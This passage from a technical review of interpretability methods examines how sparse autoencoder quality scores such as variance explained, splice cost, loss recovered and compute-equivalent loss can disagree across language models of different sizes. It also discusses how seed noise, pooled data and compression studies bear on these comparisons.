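These figures come from about 10,000 tokens per model. In Gemma-2-2B, the share drops from 77 to 9 percent if the researcher turns off the special marker that normally opens a text. Studies that skip first tokens can therefore report very different variance explained from studies that keep them, even for equally good SAEs. Using the same rule for every model doesn't fully solve the problem, because dropping the first token removes the distortion from GPT-2 but leaves nearly all of it in Pythia-1.4B.

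### Taking PC1 out of the SAE's job

Delisle and Tan's remedy, the PC1 bypass, removes the PC1 component from each activation before it enters the SAE, so the SAE learns to reconstruct only the remainder. When researchers splice the reconstruction into the model, they add the original PC1 component back unchanged, so the attention sinks still work.

The bypass frees features for other uses. On tokens with massive activations, a standard SAE in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B uses about 63 of its 64 active features for directions that overlap with PC1. One feature pointing exactly along PC1 would be enough, but the TopK objective doesn't favor that solution over many features that point partly along PC1 and whose other components cancel. Each training run finds a different combination. Removing one feature from such a combination breaks the cancellation, which makes the feature look very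 important. In the seven models with this problem, only 4 to 39.5 percent of the 50 most important features reappeared in a second training run, compared with 73 to 99.5 percent with the bypass.

Reconstruction also improved. Content FVU fell by 33.9 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8 to 4.9 percent in the other eight models, and splicing the reconstruction into the model did up to 44 percent less damage. The bypass carries one extra number per token, the PC1 coefficient, so Delisle and Tan cut the SAE to 63 features to compensate. With that cut, the bypass kept 99 percent of the gain in Qwen and 68 to 80 percent in three other models.

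With the bypass, the content FVU of the four Pythia models is 0.112, 0.147, 0.223 and 0.278, almost the same rise with model size as before. Features wasted on PC1 therefore do not explain why content error grows with size in that family. The bypass also does not fix variance explained as a metric, because the denominator still includes PC1. Researchers therefore have to report content FVU separately.

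Another treatment, whitening, can reduce the variance an SAE explains while also reducing the damage to the model's predictions. It rescales the activations before training so that PC1 no longer dominates the objective, and undoes the rescaling afterwards. In Qwen-2.5-7B, over three seeds and 64 test passages, whitening lowered content FVU by 39 percent but made total FVU 2.4 times higher, with about three quarters of the remaining error along PC1. The model's loss after splicing still fell, from 2.505 to 2.465 nats. In GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, whitening slightly lowered content FVU but slightly raised the loss, so removing PC1's influence on a score isn't enough to make the score track behavior.

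### Why equal errors can do unequal damage

Both kinds of FVU measure squared distance, and they treat every direction they cover alike. The rest of the model does not. Let $\boldsymbol{\delta} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}$ be the change that splicing makes to an activation. For a small change, the loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\delta}) \approx \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{g} \cdot \boldsymbol{\delta}$$

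where the gradient $\mathbf{g}$ lists how fast the loss changes with each number in the activation. The added loss is $\|\mathbf{g}\|\,\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|\cos\theta$, with $\theta$ the angle between the two vectors. An error at right angles to the gradient costs nothing to this order. An error that points against the gradient lowers the loss. This can happen with quite large changes too: when Delisle and Tan deleted the second principal component from Gemma-2-9B, its loss fell from 2.76 to 2.67 nats.

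Over many tokens these gains and losses tend to cancel. If the model's probabilities are accurate, a change in them helps on some tokens exactly as much as it hurts on others, and the first-order term averages to zero. The average splice cost then comes from the next term in the expansion:

$$C \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\boldsymbol{\delta}^\top G\,\boldsymbol{\delta}\right], \qquad G = J^\top F J, \qquad F = \text{diag}(\mathbf{p}) - \mathbf{p}\mathbf{p}^\top$$

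The matrix $J$ measures how much each of the model's output scores changes with each number in the activation. $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how much the output probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ change with the scores. Together they make $G$, which measures how sensitive the output is to a change in any direction in activation space. For small errors, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions before and after the splice has the same form, even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. mongoobi proposed $G$ as the right way to measure distance between an activation and its reconstruction.

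In a hypothetical example with two directions, A has a variance of 99 and a sensitivity of 0.01, and B has a variance of 1 and a sensitivity of 2.

| | Squared error along A | Squared error along B | FVU | Added loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First SAE | 1 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Second SAE | 0 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.500 |

The second SAE has half the FVU of the first but does a hundred times as much damage to the model. It loses half of the variation in a direction that contributes only 1 percent of the variance but that the model depends on.

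*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that, even in two dimensions, two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same number of active features while each preserves some information better than the other.

Delisle and Tan's deletion experiments give a real example from the middle of Pythia-160M, where PC1 holds 92.4 percent of the variance and the second component holds 0.7 percent. Replacing PC1 with its average raised the loss by 0.22 nats, and deleting the second component raised it by 0.02 nats. Per unit of variance removed, deleting the second component raised the loss about thirteen times as much. The formula for $C$ applies only loosely here because deletions are not small errors, but the difference is consistent with the finding that massive activations work as near-constants.

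### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

If SAEs systematically missed the sensitive directions, their errors should do more harm than random errors of the same length. In 2024, the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee reported that replacing a GPT-2 activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. Gurnee called the SAE errors "pathological", and the result suggested that better reconstruction might not lead to better behavior.

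The comparison depends on how the random direction is chosen. Activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in most others, so a direction chosen uniformly at random points mostly where activations barely vary. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, built a more realistic baseline. They generated pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones and perturbed the model's activations along the difference between the two. They also tried differences between two real activations. An earlier correction had used the difference between the original activation and another one, which partly erases the original and so exaggerates the damage.

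On about two million tokens, SAE errors still did far more harm than uniformly random ones, as Gurnee had found, but about as much as errors along the new directions. The match was close at layer 6 of GPT-2 but varied considerably at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim don't explain why. So SAE errors don't seem unusually harmful compared with other errors that follow the spread of real activations.

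This result also shows that variance is a rough guide to importance, since GPT-2 is, on average, more sensitive along directions in which its activations vary than along random ones. Low-variance directions can still matter, as in the invented case above, but that case is not typical. PC1 is a likely exception to the pattern, because massive activations give it far more variance than its effect on the output would suggest.

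Lee and Heimersheim also found that predictions hardly change when an activation moves a short distance, then worsen roughly in proportion to the distance. Two SAEs with small errors may therefore both be harmless even if their FVUs differ, while the same difference in FVU matters more once errors are large. The formula with $G$ would not capture such a threshold because it describes only the neighborhood of the original activation.

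### What SAE errors consist of

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the errors of 329 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used about 247,000 activations and skipped the first 200 tokens of each text, which should exclude most of the massive activations that occur at the start. A linear function of the original activation predicted 70 to 95 percent of the token-to-token variation in error size and, depending on the SAE, 15 to 72 percent of the error vector, so the errors are far from random noise. Larger and smaller SAEs on the same model also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly.

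Engels and colleagues then split each error into the part that this linear function predicts and the remainder. In the middle layers, with the number of active features held fixed, widening the dictionary shrank the predictable part but left the remainder almost constant, so a wider dictionary may not remove all of the error.

They also tested whether the two parts differ in how much they harm performance. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, they added each part back to the reconstruction separately and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size. This is evidence against a strong mismatch between reconstruction error and damage, at least in one model with massive activations mostly excluded. But each part combines many directions, so the effects of a few very sensitive ones could be averaged out.

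### Training on predictions instead of activations

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on GPT-2 for each of the two goals, which gives a direct way to see how far the goals diverge. Their end-to-end SAE is trained to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions when the reconstruction is passed through the rest of the frozen model. The training objective does not include the distance between the activation and its reconstruction.

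With the same number of active features, the end-to-end SAEs raised the model's loss less than 45 percent as much as standard SAEs did. Braun and colleagues also compared three SAEs at layer 6 that each raised the loss by 0.125 to 0.145 nats. The standard SAE used 69 features per token, while the end-to-end SAE used 28. Doubling the training data or widening the dictionary from 60 to 100 features per dimension didn't noticeably help the standard SAEs, so undertraining probably doesn't explain the gap.

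On the same subject model, the end-to-end SAE preserved behavior better than the standard SAE but did worse on the proxy, reconstructing the original activations much less accurately at every later layer. Braun and colleagues also identified a direction that has little effect on the output but that the standard SAE reproduces faithfully.

However, the reconstruction may lead to similar predictions through computations that the original model doesn't use. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a third type of SAE that also has to keep the activations at later layers close to their original values. It kept most of the gain in efficiency, needing 37 features per token, and its errors in later layers were about as small as the standard SAE's.

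### Does the mismatch in sensitivity grow with model size?

These studies show that reconstruction quality and effects on behavior can diverge within a model, but they provide little evidence about the effect of model size. Lee and Heimersheim used only GPT-2. Braun and colleagues added a one-million-parameter model trained on children's stories and found similar results. Engels and colleagues used two sizes of Gemma but measured the effect on loss only in the larger one.

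The formula for $C$ doesn't determine the direction of any trend. For a choice between two tokens, the entries of $F$ have magnitude $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one of the tokens. This is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99 percent sure. Larger models are often more confident, which would make them less sensitive, but $J$ also changes with model size and could offset this.

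mongoobi suspects that variance and sensitivity diverge more in larger models, especially in the middle layers. The proposed test uses sensitivity-weighted distortion, $\mathbb{E}[(\mathbf{g} \cdot \boldsymbol{\delta})^2]$, which needs only the gradient of the loss. If the model's probabilities are accurate, this quantity equals $\mathbb{E}[\boldsymbol{\delta}^\top G\,\boldsymbol{\delta}]$, so it would be a cheap estimate of twice the splice cost for small errors. Without the results of that test, the suspicion remains a hypothesis.

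Delisle and Tan's data allow a rougher check of whether larger models are steadily more sensitive to what SAEs miss. If they are, the damage per share of content lost, which is splice cost divided by content FVU, should rise with model size. It mostly falls. From the smallest Pythia model to the largest, the values are 1.6, 1.1, 0.5 and 0.8 nats, and in Gemma the value falls from 0.43 to 0.37. However, each splice cost comes from a single seed, and the ratio depends on the amount of content variance in each model as well as on sensitivity. A proper test would estimate $G$ at matched depths in several sizes of one family, with SAEs trained until their scores stop changing.

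## Is the behavioral yardstick comparable between small and large models?

To call a result an inversion, we need a measure of behavior that means the same thing for a small model and a large one. Researchers mostly use four, all based on next-token loss: the increase in loss from splicing, in nats; that increase as a share of the model's own loss; loss recovered; and the training compute at which a model would reach the degraded loss. These measures can rank the same two models in different orders.

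Suppose a smaller model has a loss of 4.0 nats, a larger one has a loss of 2.5, and splicing in an SAE adds 0.1 nats to each. Replacing the activations with zeros gives a loss of 10.8 nats in both models, the same as guessing evenly among about 50,000 tokens. Below, $L$ is the original loss, $C$ is the loss added by the SAE, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss with zeros. In the last row, $c$ is the model's training compute, and $c^*$ is the training compute that would give a loss of $L + C$.

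| Measure | Formula | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splice cost | $C$ | 0.1 nats | 0.1 nats |
| Relative loss | $C / L$ | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Loss recovered | $1 - C/(L_{\text{zero}} - L)$ | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| Compute-equivalent loss | $c^*/c$ | 75% | 46% |

The two models have the same splice cost. The larger model is damaged more when measured by relative loss or compute-equivalent loss, but slightly less when measured by loss recovered.

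### Splice cost and relative loss

A splice cost of $C$ nats multiplies the typical probability of the right token by $e^{-C}$, whatever the original loss was, so 0.1 nats always lowers it by about 9.5 percent. But the same 0.1 nats can be a much bigger setback for a strong model, because each further reduction in loss takes more training than the last. Splice cost also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If one model's tokens are longer, each of its predictions covers more text, so nats per token aren't directly comparable between the models.

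Dividing the splice cost by the model's own loss, $L$, removes most of the tokenizer's effect, since longer tokens raise both. The patched-loss score in mongoobi's Pythia experiments is one minus this ratio, and *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* warns that differences in original loss can affect comparisons between models. The ratio also depends on how predictable the text is. Some loss is unavoidable because the next word can't be predicted with certainty. On less predictable text, $L$ is larger, so the same splice cost gives a smaller percentage.

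Delisle and Tan measured five other models the same way as the four Pythia models, with one SAE seed and about 18,000 predictions per model. We calculated the percentages from their figures.

| Subject model | Original loss (nats) | Splice cost (nats) | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 4.540 | 0.176 | 3.87% |
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 0.159 | 4.03% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 3.39% |
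| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 8.02% |
| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 2.03% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.107 | 0.089 | 2.85% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 2.79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 3.28% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 4.60% |

The first two rows are the pair that counts as an inversion under relative loss but not in nats. Splice cost falls by 0.017 nats, but relative loss rises from 3.87 to 4.03 percent because the original loss falls by a larger proportion. Both measures use the same SAEs, text and predictions, so the results differ only because of the normalization.

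The relative figures are also very close. They would tie if splicing the SAE into the larger model raised its loss by 0.153 nats instead of 0.159, and with only one seed per model, a difference that small could be noise. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs trained with the PC1 bypass, relative loss falls from 3.85 to 3.72 percent, and the two measures no longer disagree. The 70M model was also trained on deduplicated data, while the 160M model was not, so size isn't the only difference between them.

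GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B come close to the invented example. Their splice costs differ by only about 0.0001 nats, but Gemma's relative loss is more than a third higher. Their tokenizers also differ, which confounds both comparisons.

### Why loss recovered is nearly always high

Researchers still use loss recovered, whose baseline is the increase in loss from zeroing the activations. For example, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports it for a new SAE design, averaged over three seeds.

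Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the earlier layers computed, including the identity of the current token. The remaining layers have nothing to base a prediction on, so the loss is very high and almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues point out that even a reconstruction that explains the behavior very poorly can therefore score highly. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Goodfire, has raised the same objection.

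An SAE can easily recover 90 percent of the loss in Pythia-6.9B. If replacing the model's activations with zeros gave a loss of 10.8 nats, an SAE could add 0.78 nats to the intact model's loss and still recover 90 percent. The spliced model's loss would then be 3.75, much closer to the intact 160M model's than to the intact 1.4B model's. Delisle and Tan don't report losses with zeros, but if that loss were 10.8 nats in all four Pythia models, their SAEs would recover between 97.0 and 98.6 percent. The range is narrow even though the largest increase in loss from splicing in an SAE is more than twice the smallest.

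The denominator, $L_{\text{zero}} - L$, also tends to grow as models improve, because $L$ falls. If $L_{\text{zero}}$ stays the same, an equal splice cost gives a larger model a higher score, so an inversion can appear in splice cost but not in this score. But $L_{\text{zero}}$ may not stay the same, since it depends on how each model's later layers respond to an input they never receive in normal use. Using the average activation as the baseline instead of zeros would probably give a smaller denominator, but scores from the two baselines would not be comparable.

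### How much training did the splice undo?

Gao and colleagues proposed compute-equivalent loss as a more natural measure. It is the amount of compute needed to train a model that predicts as badly as the spliced one. In 2024, they trained an SAE with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. Splicing it in raised GPT-4's loss to the level of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute, although the same SAE scored 98.2 percent on loss recovered.

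Few papers report this measure. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It splits the weights of a 67-million-parameter model into thousands of simple pieces and tests how well the model predicts when some of them are missing. It then reads $c^*$ off the model's own training curve, at the point where the full model had the same loss as the model with missing pieces.

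| Version of the model | Loss (nats) | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces kept | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Less important pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only the most important pieces kept | 3.02 | 8.0% |

An increase of 0.13 nats is less than 5 percent of the original loss, but it undoes nearly three quarters of the training. Loss falls very slowly late in training, so a small increase can correspond to a large amount of compute. The measure is therefore sensitive to small errors in the loss as well as to real damage.

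The two papers also define $c^*$ differently. Gao and colleagues use a separate model trained to the degraded loss, while Bushnaq and colleagues use an unfinished version of the same model. Unfinished models often predict worse than models whose training was planned to stop at that point, so the second method can give a higher percentage. Bushnaq and colleagues compare their 8 to 27 percent with GPT-4's 10 percent, but note that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally efficiently.

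A simple scaling law shows what the measure does as models grow. Suppose loss falls with compute as $L(c) = E + Bc^{-\alpha}$, where $E$ is the unavoidable loss and $B$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Setting $L(c^*) = L + C$ and solving gives

$$\frac{c^*}{c} = \left(1 + \frac{C}{L - E}\right)^{-1/\alpha}$$

The 75 and 46 percent in the first table come from this formula with $E = 1.7$ and $\alpha = 0.15$. The formula divides splice cost by $L - E$, the part of the loss that more training could remove. As a model improves, $L - E$ shrinks by a larger proportion than $L$ does, so compute-equivalent loss penalizes large models even more than relative loss does.

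This can change the result for Delisle and Tan's models. For Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B, variance explained agrees with both splice cost and relative loss. If $E$ is above 1.58 nats for these passages, however, the larger model is worse by compute-equivalent loss, which makes the pair an inversion. The two Gemma models are a reverse inversion both in nats and as a share of loss. If $E$ is above 0.69 nats, the larger Gemma would be worse by compute-equivalent loss, in agreement with variance explained. We calculated these thresholds ourselves, assuming that one scaling law fits both models in each pair. The value of $E$ for these passages is unknown.

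Pythia-6.9B can be compared directly with a smaller model, without a scaling law. With the SAE spliced in, its loss is 3.205 nats, slightly higher than the 3.190 of the intact 1.4B model. The Pythia models all trained on about the same number of tokens, so the splice cancels the benefit of roughly five times as much training compute. The splice does more damage to the 6.9B model than to any smaller Pythia model by every measure that can be computed from the published table.

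Splice cost is better for measuring how far the predictions moved, and compute-equivalent loss is better for measuring how much of the model's ability the SAE captures. An inversion that appears under both measures is much more convincing than one that appears under only one.

### From average loss to changed decisions

All four measures are calculated from average loss, but people who use a model care about its answers. The average can rise because many predictions became slightly less confident or because a few went badly wrong. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is also usually an average over tokens. If the original model's probabilities are accurate, the KL divergence equals splice cost on average, so it has many of the same problems.

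The best evidence on how these averages relate to behavior comes from research on model compression, which reduces the computing resources a model needs by storing its weights less precisely or removing some of them. Like a model with an SAE spliced in, a compressed model approximates the original, and researchers often judge it by KL divergence.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) studied 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Felicio gave each copy and its original the same text and counted how often their most likely next tokens differed. For copies of one model on one kind of text, the share of changed tokens grew roughly as the square root of KL divergence. This is because a small change of size $\epsilon$ in the model's output scores moves the gap between the top two tokens in proportion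 to $\epsilon$, while KL divergence grows in proportion to $\epsilon^2$.

The constant in this relation varied about fourfold across models and texts, mainly because the relation uses the square root of the average KL divergence rather than the average of each token's square root. If every token has a divergence of 0.04 nats, the average square root is 0.2. If a quarter of the tokens have a divergence of 0.16 nats and the rest have none, the average divergence is still 0.04 nats, but the average square root is 0.1, so we should expect about half as many changed tokens. Math problems resemble the second case, because most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence.

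Felicio then compared pairs of copies whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10 percent. KL divergence put the copies in the wrong order in 0.2 percent of pairs when both came from the same model and were tested on the same text, and in 10.8 percent when both the model and the text differed. The second figure matters more here because an inversion always involves two different models. But it probably overstates the problem for SAE studies that test both models on the same text, since the type of text accounts for much of the variation.

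Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, did better. It misordered 1.3 percent of the pairs in which both the model and the text differed, and the share of changed tokens was typically about 1.05 times the total variation. Researchers who can run both versions of a model can count the changed tokens directly, with no extra runs. They need to compute the output scores precisely, because at the usual 16-bit precision the top two tokens were exactly tied in typically about 1 percent of positions. These ties accounted for most of the changes when the damage was very small.

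Even the number of changed tokens doesn't determine how well a model performs. Felicio compared two ways of removing weights from Gemma-3-4B. Both gave a KL divergence of 0.10 nats on math problems and changed nearly the same share of tokens, but one lowered the model's accuracy by 33.3 percentage points and the other raised it by 4.8.

### When fidelity scores stop ranking quality

*Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 compressed versions of a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters and 41 versions of Devstral, a 24-billion-parameter coding model. It compared each version's KL divergence from the original model with its average score on benchmarks that included coding, math and following instructions. Across all versions, those with higher divergence tended to score lower, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among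 the versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 for Qwen (17 versions) and −0.24 for Devstral (16 versions). In these same groups, the change in average log loss, which is the same quantity as splice cost, was about as weakly correlated with scores, at +0.09 and −0.25.

The authors explain this with an exact formula. If a compressed model and its original differ on $v$ of $N$ questions, and a fraction $f$ of those differences are improvements, then

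$$\text{score}_{\text{compressed}} = \text{score}_{\text{original}} + \frac{v(2f - 1)}{N}$$

If 20 of 200 answers change, the score stays the same when half the changes are improvements, but falls by six percentage points when only four are. Near the original, KL divergence tracked the number of changed answers, with correlations of +0.94 for Qwen and +0.55 for Devstral, but it was only weakly related to the share of changes that were improvements.

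Part of the collapse may be statistical. Nikolić and colleagues chose the boundary of the near-original zone so that the correlation inside it was not significant, which makes a weak correlation there less surprising. They got similar results when they selected the versions that kept at least 99 percent of the original score (−0.07 and −0.23). But those versions also differ only slightly in quality, and such small differences are hard to detect against the noise in benchmark scores. Because each zone contains so few versions, they don't conclude that the true correlation is zero.

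The result is also a weaker objection to splice cost than it first appears. An SAE test checks whether the model gives the same answers as before, so a correct answer that the original model would have gotten wrong counts as a failure to preserve behavior, even though someone choosing a compressed model would welcome it. For testing an SAE, the number of changed answers therefore matters more than the benchmark score, and KL divergence tracked that number fairly well within each model. Felicio's results suggest that comparing divergences between models is the harder problem.

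Neither study tested SAEs. Compression usually changes weights throughout a model, whereas an SAE splice replaces the activations at one layer and leaves the weights unchanged. The errors may also differ. Most of the compression methods Felicio tested affected the choice between the top tokens much as random noise would, and Felicio warns against assuming the results hold for changes that act differently. An SAE with a small sparsity budget may drop a rare concept entirely while reproducing common ones well, which could change a few answers completely and leave the average almost unchanged. At the same KL divergence, only removing whole layers changed tokens at a significantly different rate from the other methods, so errors concentrated in one part of a model may need to be measured separately.

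## How can noise or pooled data produce an apparent inversion?

An inversion occurs when two measures rank two models in opposite orders, so anything that flips one ranking can create an apparent inversion. Chance can flip a ranking when the models are nearly tied, and averaging can flip one when the SAEs differ in something besides the subject model. Both risks are high here because most comparisons use only two to five subject models, often with one SAE for each.

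### Six matching signs, one comparison

In the middle layers of the first Pythia log, Pythia-410M did better on variance explained at all six sparsity budgets, while Pythia-70M did better on the patched-loss score. mongoobi considers this consistency stronger evidence than the result at any single budget.

A sign test shows how strong it would be if the six results were independent. If model size made no difference to the patched-loss score, each of the six differences would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The chance of all six having the same sign would be

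$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 = \tfrac{1}{32} \approx 0.03$$

which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. But all six results come from the same two subject models, the same training text and the same token budget, with one training seed per SAE. If Pythia-410M happened to be unusually hard for SAEs at that layer, all six signs would probably be negative together. The number of independent results that $n$ correlated ones are worth is roughly

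$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between any two of them. With $n = 6$ and $\rho = 0.9$, this gives 1.09. As evidence about model size, the six budgets are worth little more than one comparison, and a single comparison has to come out one way or the other. Running more budgets only tells us whether the result for this pair depends on $k$.

### What an error bar covers

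The measured difference between two models would change if researchers used other test passages, retrained the SAEs, or picked other subject models of the same sizes. If these sources of variation are independent, the variance of the average difference $\bar{D}$ is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\bar{D}) \approx 2\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \frac{2\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{text}}}{T}$$

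with $S$ SAE seeds per model and $T$ test passages. Here $\sigma_{\text{model}}$ is how much models of the same size differ from one another, for example because they started training from different random weights. More seeds and more text shrink the last two terms, but they leave the first one unchanged.

The intervals in the first Pythia log measure only the variation due to the choice of test text, because mongoobi computed them by resampling the 200 test sequences 5,000 times. At $k = 8$ in the three-model sweep, the patched-loss interval was 0.232 to 0.478 for the 70M model and 0.094 to 0.404 for the 410M model. If we treat these intervals as independent, the difference of 0.103 is about one standard error, so the choice of text alone could have produced it. This test is crude, though, because if both models were tested on the same passages, a passage that is hard for one is probably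 hard for the other, and comparing the models passage by passage would cancel much of that variation.

Later, mongoobi retrained the SAEs with four seeds. This gave a much narrower interval for the difference but did not show that longer training would reverse the difference's sign.

### How far do scores move when only the seed changes?

Chanin ran six SAEBench evaluations five times each on one published SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. The SAE stayed the same, so any change in its score was noise. To tell two SAEs apart from one run each, with 95 percent confidence, their scores have to differ by more than

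$$t\sqrt{2}\,s \approx 3.93\,s$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation over the five runs and $t = 2.78$ allows for estimating $s$ from so few.

| Evaluation | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with five features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated feature descriptions | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
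| Spurious correlation removal, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last two evaluations delete features and measure the effect on probes. Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting the features for one concept, such as gender, stops a probe for another concept, such as profession, from relying on the first. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether deleting the features for one class harms that class's probe more than the others. With 50 features, two SAEs would have to differ on this second test by almost as much as the whole score.

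Other choices in the evaluation can matter more than the seed. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports average scores for feature descriptions in Pythia-160M across four random draws. The averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.52 on one metric and from 0.61 to 0.63 on another.

Retraining the SAE adds more noise. Chanin trained four similar versions of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B, with three seeds each and 300 million tokens per run. Of 34 scores, only seven distinguished the versions clearly better than chance. For nine scores, each seed gave a different best version, which is fewer than the roughly 13 expected if the best version were picked at random (a 3-in-8 chance per score).

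The result that matters most for inversions is that reconstruction was more repeatable than behavior. Variance explained ranked the four versions identically for every seed, while the average rank correlation between seeds was 0.73 for the score based on cross-entropy. The versions were very similar, and both measures separated SAEs of clearly different designs well. But if the same imbalance holds between subject models, the proxy will reliably favor one of them while noise decides which one behavior favors. Suppose variance explained always favors the larger model, whose true advantage in splice cost is $\delta$, and the noise in the measured difference is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance of an apparent inversion is then

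$$P = \Phi\left(-\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 50 percent if the models are tied, 16 percent if $\delta$ equals $\sigma$, and 2 percent if it is twice $\sigma$.

Delisle and Tan measured each splice cost with one SAE seed, so the same reasoning applies here. Their inversion between Pythia-70M and Pythia-6.9B depends on a gap of 0.062 nats, which is reliable if the standard deviation of splice cost between seeds is below about 0.022 nats. The reverse inversion between their two Gemma models depends on a gap of 0.008 nats, which would require a standard deviation below about 0.003 nats.

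### Do the scores track known features?

A score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. To test this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs, each with 4,096 features, on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. Chanin matched each learned direction to a true one and measured each SAE's true quality by the average cosine similarity of the matched pairs.

Probing with 16 features tracked true quality fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 on tasks about directions the SAEs had room to learn. Targeted probe perturbation had about zero correlation with true quality at its standard setting. For spurious correlation removal, the correlation was 0.65 when the test deleted 10 features but −0.64 when it deleted 500, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Even with 10 deletions, a perfect SAE built from the true directions scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. If a score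 like this disagrees with behavior on a larger model, the cause may be the score rather than the model's size.

Chanin also took a real SAE for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its decoder so that each feature was paired with another feature's direction, which ruins the reconstruction. Probing accuracy fell only from 0.858 to 0.857, and the score for feature descriptions stayed at 0.790, because neither evaluation uses the decoder. Splice cost depends on the decoder, so a worse decoder on a larger model would raise splice cost and leave both proxies unchanged.

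Noise can also produce an apparent inversion when scores are close to the maximum. In the artificial setting, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 when a 16-feature probe had to detect a single known direction, although true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The correlation between score and true quality was 0.49 on this task and 0.76 on a harder version with four features. When the tools for two subject models both score near the maximum, noise largely determines which one ranks higher, so the ranking will contradict any clear difference in behavior about half the time.

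### Simpson's paradox

Pooling can create an inversion even when every measurement is exact. In Simpson's paradox, a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within each group. Suppose a researcher collects ten SAEs for a small subject model and ten for a large one. Nine of the small model's SAEs use 128 features per token and one uses 16. Only one of the large model's SAEs uses 128, and the other nine use 16.

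| | Variance explained, small model | Variance explained, large model | Splice cost, small model | Splice cost, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 16$ | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| $k = 128$ | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Average of ten SAEs | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

At each budget, the large model does better on both measures. In the averages, it has higher variance explained, but splicing in its SAEs degrades its predictions more than twice as much. This looks like an inversion, but it appears only because most of the large model's SAEs could use fewer features. Collections of public SAEs carry this risk because different teams trained them with different settings.

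Pooling can also hide a disagreement, as it does in the Pythia log. Across all 12 middle-layer SAEs, variance explained and the patched-loss score correlate at +0.474, because raising $k$ improves both. When mongoobi subtracted the average at each $k$ from both measures, leaving only the differences between the two models, the correlation became −0.943. In the early layers, the same adjustment lowered the correlation from +0.907 to +0.353.

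The correlation of −0.943 is weaker evidence than it looks, because with two models at one value of $k$ a correlation can only be +1 or −1. Combining six budgets gives six pairs of differences, and each difference enters the calculation twice with opposite signs. The result is strongly negative mainly because the two differences in every pair have opposite signs, which the table of differences already showed. mongoobi makes a similar point and treats the number as a check on the sign. Even with $k$ fixed, the groups also differed in SAE training, with the larger model's SAE less fully trained.

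### Seventy-five circuits, five models

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give a larger example in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied how five Pythia models copy a token from earlier in a sequence. For each model, they ran a circuit-finding algorithm under five conditions: four ranges of token frequency, from rare to common, and a control that mixed them. They ran each condition on three separate draws of data, which gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits.

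One of their measures is the share of the model's connections that the circuit keeps. Another is the share of the circuits' connections that appear under all five conditions. Over the pooled circuits, these two measures have a rank correlation of 0.96. Within a single model, the average correlation is 0.01. The averages for each model show where the pooled figure comes from:

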